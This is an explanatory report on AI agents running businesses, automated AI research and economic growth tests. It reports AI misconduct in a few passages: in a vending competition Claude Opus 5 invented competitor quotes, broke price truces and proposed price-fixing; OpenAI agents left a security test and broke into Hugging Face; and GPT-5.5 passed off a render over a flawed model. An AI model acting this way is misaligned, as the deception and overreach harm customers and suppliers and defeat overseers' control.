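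In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 from a start of $500, Futurism reports. This 16-fold increase, made without help, is much better than Claudius's result in its first month. However, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly eight times as much. Andon Labs calculated that figure rather than taking it from a human player's score, so the gap between agents and real shopkeepers could be smaller.

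Andon Labs later had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run rival vending machines on the same street, where they could email each other under pseudonyms. In the August results, Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This isn't comparable with the $8,000, because each agent's earnings now depended on its rivals.

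Some of Opus 5's methods would get a real company into trouble. It invented quotes from competitors when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 price truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Over six runs, it paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds. It noted that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law, but later made similar proposals. The score counts only the year-end balance, so a later lawsuit would not reduce it.

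The opposite had happened in May, when Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but earned less in the simulation, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Results from one model can't establish that honesty caused the lower earnings. Still, a higher score is good news for a business only if the agent earned the money in ways the business could defend.

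In July, OpenAI's agents left a security test and broke into Hugging Face. The incident showed that agents can act far outside their instructions, which is dangerous, but it didn't show that they could keep a company solvent for a year.

### A shop with a lease

The most ambitious trial is Andon Market, a boutique that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna sets the prices and picks the products. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that these include word games and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

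Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, which goes well beyond anything Claudius did. However, it made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely.

People greet the customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Pirate Wires reports that people also became involved before Luna dismissed an employee for repeated lateness and other problems. Andon Labs announced the dismissal as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a person.

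Andon Labs has since opened other businesses, including a café in Stockholm. In each, a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. Co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), although the agents employ people for physical work.

These reports come from the first weeks and months, which is too early to judge whether the businesses can support themselves. Even survival would prove little for a while, because with $100,000 in the bank, Andon Market could lose $2,500 a month and still be open when its lease ran out. A better test would be its profit after rent, wages and the cost of every hour Andon Labs' own staff spent fixing problems.

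### Commissioned projects and set tasks

Each of these shops is a single case with unusual owners. Two tests of paid work cover far more ground, and both use human graders. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a collection of projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. They come from 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks that experienced professionals wrote to resemble their own work. The comparison below draws on Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

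| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects | 1,320 tasks written by experts in 44 occupations |
| Typical product | Videos, 3D models, designs | Reports, spreadsheets, emails |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Graders | People who compare the agent's work with the freelancer's | Experts who compare the agent's work with a professional's |
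| What counts as success | Work at least as good as the freelancer's | A win or a tie |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

These scores suggest very different levels of ability. One explanation is that the tests differ in how much work an agent has to get right. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment customer from a supplied price list. One project in the Remote Labor Index is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and the client must be willing to accept all of it.

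The medium probably matters even more, because models are weaker at visual work than at text. Project length seems to matter less than one would expect. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some that take a person hours. Time horizons therefore fit this work badly, because they rest on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. Using a time horizon from programming to predict when agents will be able to run a design studio relies on the same assumption.

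Agents in the original Remote Labor Index runs were also held back by a limit of one hour per project and a lack of much of the software they needed. On GDPval, ties account for 14 of the 74 points in the record score, and about 5% of the tasks ask for forecasts of periods that have since passed, so an agent could look up what happened. GPT-5.2 Pro set that record, but it was probably already out of date, because Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten a model closely related to GPT-5.2 Pro in a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis.

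By July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, from Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.) The best agent completed six when the test came out less than a year earlier. Part of the rise may come from the harness, which now gives agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises their work. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% with the same harness. Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more to run, so the model itself is likely to account for much of the difference between the two.

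This is rapid progress, but the agent still fails on about five projects out of six. Freelancers earned an average of about $600 per project. If a client tried Fable 5 on every project and paid a freelancer the full fee whenever it failed, a 15.8% success rate would save money only if each attempt cost less than about $95, not counting the time spent checking the results.

Checking agents' work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for earlier models matched those of human graders. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.3% and 8.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which is the kind of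 work that agents do poorly. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose an agent, but not decide whether to accept the agent's work.

Progress on ordinary written work looks more gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of abrupt jumps in particular kinds of work. This favours the third account of the autumn's agents, but only for tasks that a model can do in text.

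None of these tests comes close to measuring whether an agent can run a business. In both the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, the agent gets clear instructions and submits its work once, with no chance to ask what the client meant or respond to complaints. Brand and Burnham think that even if agents scored almost perfectly, people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do. At the studio, a GDPval task would be like correcting an invoice and a Remote Labor Index task like producing the brochure a client ordered, but neither test would include finding the client.

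### How much autonomy people give agents

Good results in trials would not show how much work people hand over to agents. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic analysed sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, where it could follow the work from beginning to end. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on its models. Those agents do more varied work, but Anthropic could see only one call at a time.

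In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without a jump when a new model came out.

Anthropic argues that if turn length depended only on what models can do, it would have jumped with each release, so other factors must have contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious projects or improvements to the product. From this the company infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites its own employees' use of Claude Code, where the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while the average number of human interventions per session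 fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Such a gap probably exists, but the smooth rise in turn length is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Users need time to discover what a new model can do, so even a sudden gain in capability could lengthen turns gradually. A turn can also be long because the agent is slow. Anthropic compares the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, partly because failure in METR's tests has no consequences.

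That last point limits the overhang. Someone who would lose $400 from a failed job has good reason not to delegate it to an agent that succeeds half the time, because that success rate is far below the adoption threshold. Some of the apparent unused autonomy is sensible caution, which won't go away as people become more familiar with agents.

Experienced users give Claude Code more autonomy but also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

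Among the agents that customers had built, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But customers may also review an agent's work afterwards, where Anthropic can't see it. The remaining 27% is a poor guide to how many firms run themselves, because it could include routine work such as checking every few minutes that a computer system is still running.

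Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The sample overrepresents work that takes many steps, such as programming, but it still gives little sign that agents were running sales departments or accounts offices at the start of 2026.

Anthropic was studying its own product, using its own model to interpret the records, and it benefits if customers conclude they should trust agents more. The study covered no other company's models. But Anthropic also published findings that don't help its case, such as the longest turns becoming somewhat shorter after mid-January. It suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

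Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October and April. It examines who made the decisions and doesn't extend the figures on turn length. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction from a person led Claude to take about ten actions.

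Users who knew more about the subject of their task succeeded considerably more often. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if there was firm evidence for it, such as code that passed its tests. Users who seemed to be novices in the subject reached that standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. The gap remained when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work. Programmers did only slightly better than people in other occupations, so understanding the problem mattered more than skill at coding.

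This complicates the idea of an overhang, because if people supply knowledge that the agent lacks, and not just permission, removing them makes the work worse. However, the study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, where the most independent agents would be.

### Work that software can check

Software probably leads because a mistake in a program is relatively easy to find. An agent can run the code, see it fail and try again, and a programmer can test the result without reading every line. But automatic tests check only some of what makes work usable.

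In August 2025, METR published a small study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then examined 15 of the solutions by hand and found that none was ready to use. Four of those 15 had passed the projects' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and most had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed. The tasks took people 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work still had some value.

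Both projects had strict standards, the harness was basic, and the model is now several generations old. Current models do far better on automated tests such as SWE-Bench Pro V2. Anthropic's June study found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. Better code would explain the drop, but so would a change in how people use the agent, since the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis doubled over the same period.

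Agents still often stop short of a finished product. Google tests them on 30 programming tasks for its Android phone system and records both how many they fully solve and how close each attempt came. In the September results in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of the tasks, although its attempts got 82% of the way on average. In a newer edition, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 40%, and its attempts got 81% of the way. With only 30 tasks, Sonnet's true solve rate could be anywhere from 24% to 56%. If METR repeated its manual review with these newer models, we would know much better how much work they leave for people.

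Most business work has no equivalent of a programmer's tests, so agents are likely to run alone first where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, as in matching payments to invoices. Project Vend fits this pattern, since Claudius made fewer sales at a loss once it had to look up an item's cost before quoting a price. Looking up costs would not have stopped the onion contract, because nobody thought to check whether it was legal until someone who knew about the law read the messages.

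## Whether AI has begun to improve itself without people

An agent that ran a firm's accounts for years without help would still be weak evidence of the runaway progress that Good and Vinge had in mind, because such progress depends on machines designing better machines. If people still have to do part of the design work, their speed limits the process, so the share of AI research that people still do matters a great deal.

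People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could describe almost every technology in history. Altman's "larval" version requires little more than that. Anthropic reserves the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues instead test for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power for training stay the same.

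### Who does each step

Improving a model takes roughly six steps: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, judging the result, and training the next model with whatever worked. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, its later update with figures to October, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The other percentages show how often OpenAI's agents completed each kind of task without help.

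| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Very little high-level planning | Set the priorities |
| Design an experiment | Contributes, but struggles with planning | Direct and correct the plans |
| Write the code | Over 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its own software; 43% success at building research infrastructure | Review the code |
| Run it | 79% success at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them | Step in when a launch goes wrong |
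| Judge the result | 58% success at analytical tasks | Decide which ideas and results to pursue |
| Train the successor | Helps with the code and the monitoring | Decide whether to scale up, pause or release |

The success rates in OpenAI's September report are estimates. The company had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and it excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. That probably removes a lot of open-ended work, such as interpreting ambiguous results, and inflates the success rates. According to TechRadar, agents also produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

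However, people may not keep the judging step for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. But making a good decision about one experiment is easier than choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next year.

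### What the laboratories count

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this figure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

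Anthropic used its own models to rate the work based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Claude might get credit in the records for a task that a person had spent a day preparing. The size of the rise also depends on where the boundary lies. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it up to AL4.

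Outsiders may soon be able to check Anthropic's claim about how much of its research and development Claude drives. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's.

People supervising agents at this scale don't read most of the agents' intermediate work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks each action before it happens, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. These are safety checks, and researchers presumably also look at the results they asked for.

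OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't require independence or a minimum success rate. In the six months OpenAI examined, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

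The agents have improved quickly. Between March and October, their unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 46% rate is still below half, so the agents' 50% time horizon on this work is probably less than four hours. In METR's tests, the best model of April had a 50% time horizon of roughly 17 hours. Real research tasks have vaguer goals than test tasks, so an agent's time horizon on a test is probably a poor guide to how long it can do research alone.

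OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure counts running time, so three agents that each spend eight hours on a dead end add three agent-workdays.

### From a share of work to a speed-up

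Suppose Anthropic's 26% were a share of working time, and that this time fell to zero. A project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. More generally, if AI takes over a share f of the working time and does that part s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows how much depends on the work that AI leaves to people.

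| Share of time AI takes over | Speed-up if that time falls to zero | Speed-up if AI is four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.9 |

To double the speed of research, AI would have to eliminate half the time it takes. If AI works only four times as fast as a person, research becomes slightly less than four times as fast even when AI does 99% of the work.

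Anthropic's real speed-up could be below 1.35, because the 26% measures work rather than time and somebody still has to supervise that work. It could also be above 1.35, because this calculation ignores the time AI saves on the much larger share of work at AL3.

Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but writing code is only part of the job. If it used to take 30% of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go only 1.36 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has since become the bottleneck. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising while people choose the direction, and it treats full recursive self-improvement as a separate scenario.

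A survey in OpenAI's update gives another rough estimate of the speed-up. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, the headcount answer would mean that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, a speed-up of about 1.7. The same reasoning applied to computing power gives about 1.4. Both figures are probably too high, because a team that loses 40% of its people but keeps all its computing power should lose less than 40% of its output. The question was also hypothetical, but these researchers use the agents every day, and their answers suggest a gain well below tenfold.

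### Do good ideas run out too quickly?

If AI did all six steps, research would speed up as the software improved, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. But the easiest improvements come first, and each later one takes more work to find, which would limit the speedup.

The returns parameter, r, compares these two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. When software efficiency doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability.

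For example, a fully automated laboratory that had done 100 units of research in its history and now did 100 a year would need 12 months to double its total. The next doubling would require 200 units and the one after that 400, so the laboratory could keep doubling its total every 12 months only if its AI researchers sped up. For simplicity, the upgrades to these researchers in the table come at the end of each doubling.

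| r | Efficiency gain per doubling of research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. If r is below 1, progress slows even though no person is delaying it. Good's argument therefore requires r to be above 1, and Cunningham and colleagues reject his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

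The parameter also connects to the growth equation used earlier, dA/dt = kA^(1+e). If research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, A, then

e = 1 − 1/r

An r of 2 gives an e of 0.5, so in theory efficiency would become infinite at a finite date. An r of 1 gives exponential growth. An r of 0.5 gives an e of −1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last.

Cunningham and colleagues' "return to R&D" measures the same thing as r when growth is steady. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to be roughly tripling each year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3) = 1, which is on the borderline.

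Other figures they collect give a wide range around it. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from 2.5 times for the first stage of training in the largest models to 10 times for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, r is between 0.8 and 2.1. If effort only doubles, the low end of the estimates for staff numbers, r is between 1.3 and 3.3. Most of these values are above 1, but nobody can say with confidence that a fully automated loop would accelerate, because the efficiency estimates measure different things and those for models since 2024 are especially uncertain.

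### Computing power and unfinished automation

The laboratory in the example needed only researchers, but real laboratories also need computing power to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a company's chips can run 20 large experiments a week, ten times as many AI researchers could suggest more experiments and perhaps choose better ones, but the company could still run only 20. An attempt to measure how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive.

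Some improvements in software also work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the equation

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is software efficiency and T is computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Better software would then pile up unused, however quickly AI invented it.

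A step that only people can do has a similar effect, because it limits the speed-up however fast the other steps become. The loop might accelerate strongly until it reached that limit. Research would then run at a fixed speed while new ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would slow again.

Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others. For example, if training had two necessary parts that each used one unit of computing power, and AI made one of them ten times as efficient, the total would fall from 2 units to 1.1. Even if that part needed no computing power at all, the total would still be 1 unit, so overall efficiency could at most double. Someone who measured progress only during the spurt could easily mistake it for an intelligence explosion.

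If AI helps mainly where software can check the answer, progress could accelerate in programming, mathematics and optimising AI itself, but not in business work whose results are harder to check. However, an AI that was good only at checkable problems might discover how to make models learn efficiently from a few examples, which would help in all areas, including business.

The investment loop in Altman's argument could loosen the limit on computing power. In the most complete version of the model, that loop can sustain an acceleration that better software alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues leave the investment loop out of their estimate of today's loop, partly because it works more slowly.

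### How strong the loop is now

People are still involved in AI research, so the strength of AI's self-improvement today depends on how much a better model speeds up their work. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers: the return to research, the capability gained from better algorithms, and the research productivity gained from better capability. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

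On Epoch's capability index, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. The estimate of the actual figure starts from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

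Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be strengthening. They also think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and cite a METR survey of technical workers that found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table repeats their calculation with these lower gains and with other values of the return, keeping the 16 points fixed.

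| Productivity gain from AI | Return of 0.83 | Return of 1 | Return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one of the nine combinations is above 1, and it pairs the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress with the least believable productivity gain. Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger fits the top row, where a value of 0.14 would have to be about seven times larger to reach 1. Much of the disagreement between him and more worried observers could therefore depend on how much they trust researchers' reports of their own productivity.

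A more serious weakness is that 9% is an average over more than a year. If the gain had risen from twofold to fourfold over only the last four points, each of those points would have added 19%, and the loop would already have passed the 15% mark. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the return has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The results of AI research are better evidence of self-improvement than the amount of work that goes into it. Epoch's index rose in a straight line over the two years to September 2026, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. In the six months to July, the share of research computing power that OpenAI gave to its own coding agents grew 100-fold, but it started from a low level, and a model trained with that help might not appear for months. If the index is still rising in a straight line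 a year from now, the extra work will have produced much less progress than the laboratories' activity figures suggest.

A more direct measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. In November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity after the first stage of training had fallen over time, and asked other companies to do the same. If perplexity began to fall faster without extra computing power, that would be good evidence that research had sped up, though it wouldn't show whether people or AI had caused the speedup.

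There is little evidence from outside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in January that existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research. It warned that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

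Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025, forecasters gave an 8% chance and experts a 20% chance that effective computing power (which combines more chips with better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since an AI might be able to build a successor without making progress three times as fast.

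### The companies' written thresholds

Both companies have defined levels of AI research ability that they treat as dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude that this had happened if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if a new generation of models arrived in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months.

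Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI. It hasn't declared that level reached, although it warned in its share offering papers that this might happen "imminently". When OpenAI announced a research intern, it didn't declare that a model had reached its High level either. An assistant that needs help with most of the half-day tasks it completes successfully seems weaker than a good mid-career engineer, but a researcher can run several at once, which makes the comparison hard. It is clearer that the Critical level hasn't been reached, because OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and choose which results to pursue.

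The two companies' thresholds are far apart. By Amdahl's law, doubling the pace requires AI to remove half of the working time, while a fivefold pace requires it to remove 80%. AI could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold while people still did a large part of the work. METR (2026) considers that period important. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because its argument did not account for the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it. METR also thought that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

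Any test that requires a sustained change will also detect it late. If a generation of models took four weeks instead of five months, a company that waited three months to confirm the change would have trained three more generations by then.

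## Whether the economy shows a break

If agents were replacing labour wholesale, the effect should eventually appear in national statistics. American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but only at about its average rate since 1947, so there is no break so far. This could mean either that AI's gains are small or that they have yet to appear in the data.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

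In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to look for a break in economic growth. He defines the economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. Fast progress in computing alone can't cause this, because most production also needs labour, energy and materials. Whether growth gets that high depends on how readily computers can replace those inputs.

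The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace labour with machines. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 12.5% more machinery per worker, the elasticity is about 1.25, and machines take a slightly larger share of costs than before (0.9 × 1.125 = 1.01). If firms use only 8% more, the elasticity is about 0.8 and the share shrinks (0.9 × 1.08 = 0.97). As machines improve, they gradually take over production if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, they become a cheap input of little importance and the shortage of labour limits growth.

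The share matters because of this equation:

g_Y = α(g_A + g_K) + (1 − α)g_L

Here g_Y is the growth of output, g_A is the rate at which machines improve, g_K and g_L are the growth in the amount of machinery and labour, and α is capital's share of income. Suppose machines improve by 10% a year, their number grows by 5% a year and labour doesn't grow. If α is 10%, output grows by 1.5% a year. If α is 80%, output grows by 12% a year, and the extra output pays for more machines, which raises growth again.

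In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. An economic singularity therefore doesn't require Good's self-improving machines. It also wouldn't make workers poor in this model. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

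Nordhaus tested seven predictions against American data. The last column of the table adds newer figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The BLS figures come from its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and the Stanford figures come from *Tracking the economic singularity*. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

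| What should happen | Nordhaus's data | His result | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight shift the other way | Negative | None comparable |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity grew 1.3% a year over 1949–2014, with a slight downward drift | Negative | 1.0% a year over 2019–25 |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Up by nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 47% in late 2026, a record |
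| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising rate | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% over 2000–12 | Negative | None comparable |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital per unit of output fell 0.2% a year over 2000–12 | Negative | Fell about 0.1% a year over 2019–25 |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% of it in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive | Software and research still gaining share |
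| Wage growth rises | 2.6% a year in the 1990s, 1.5% over 2000–13 | Negative | 1.0% in the year to September 2026 |

Computers behave as the theory predicts. Nordhaus calculates that with an elasticity of 1.25 and prices falling by 10% a year, computers' share of consumer spending would have risen from 2.0% to 2.6% in the decade after 2000, which is almost exactly what happened. But computers were such a small part of spending that this would have raised consumption growth only from 1.20% to 1.26% a year.

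Nordhaus estimated how long the trends in the two positive tests would take to produce a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If that share keeps rising at its recent rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to produce a singularity.

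These dates are the weakest part of the paper. They extend a trend in a straight line, although the theory predicts acceleration and growth in the simulation looks ordinary for decades before it rises sharply. Nordhaus also accepts that capital's share may have risen because of housing or faulty measurement. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that Nordhaus relies on fairly short-term data and strong assumptions about what technological change looks like. The tests are more useful for checking the present economy than for predicting dates, and Nordhaus recommends repeating them.

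Nordhaus considered whether the internet had produced real gains that the statistics missed. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and anything that made them more productive would show up in their own output. He put the unmeasured value of personal internet use at about $135 billion in 2015, which would have added only 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The same reasoning applies to agents. If an agent helps the design studio produce more, the increase should appear in the studio's sales, but help with an owner's holiday plans could go uncounted.

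### Stanford's tracker

Nordhaus revised the paper in 2021 and still concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks 12 indicators, including some of his. In July 2026 it graded two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. Output growth and both productivity measures were among the six neutral indicators.

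The strong grades went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business assets. But the lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level and deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both indicators are moving in the direction the theory predicts, but the lab describes them as continuing a historical rise, and nothing suggests that AI has changed their pace.

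The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because the prediction is ambiguous. Capital might build up before automation raises output much, which would push the ratio up. But once machines could run production by themselves, each unit of capital would produce more and the ratio would fall. His negative result on that test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

One of the lab's additions bears directly on Altman's idea of robots that build robots. It measures how much of a dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. That share would be 100% if machines made all the machines, but it is flat or slightly falling.

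### Productivity since 2019

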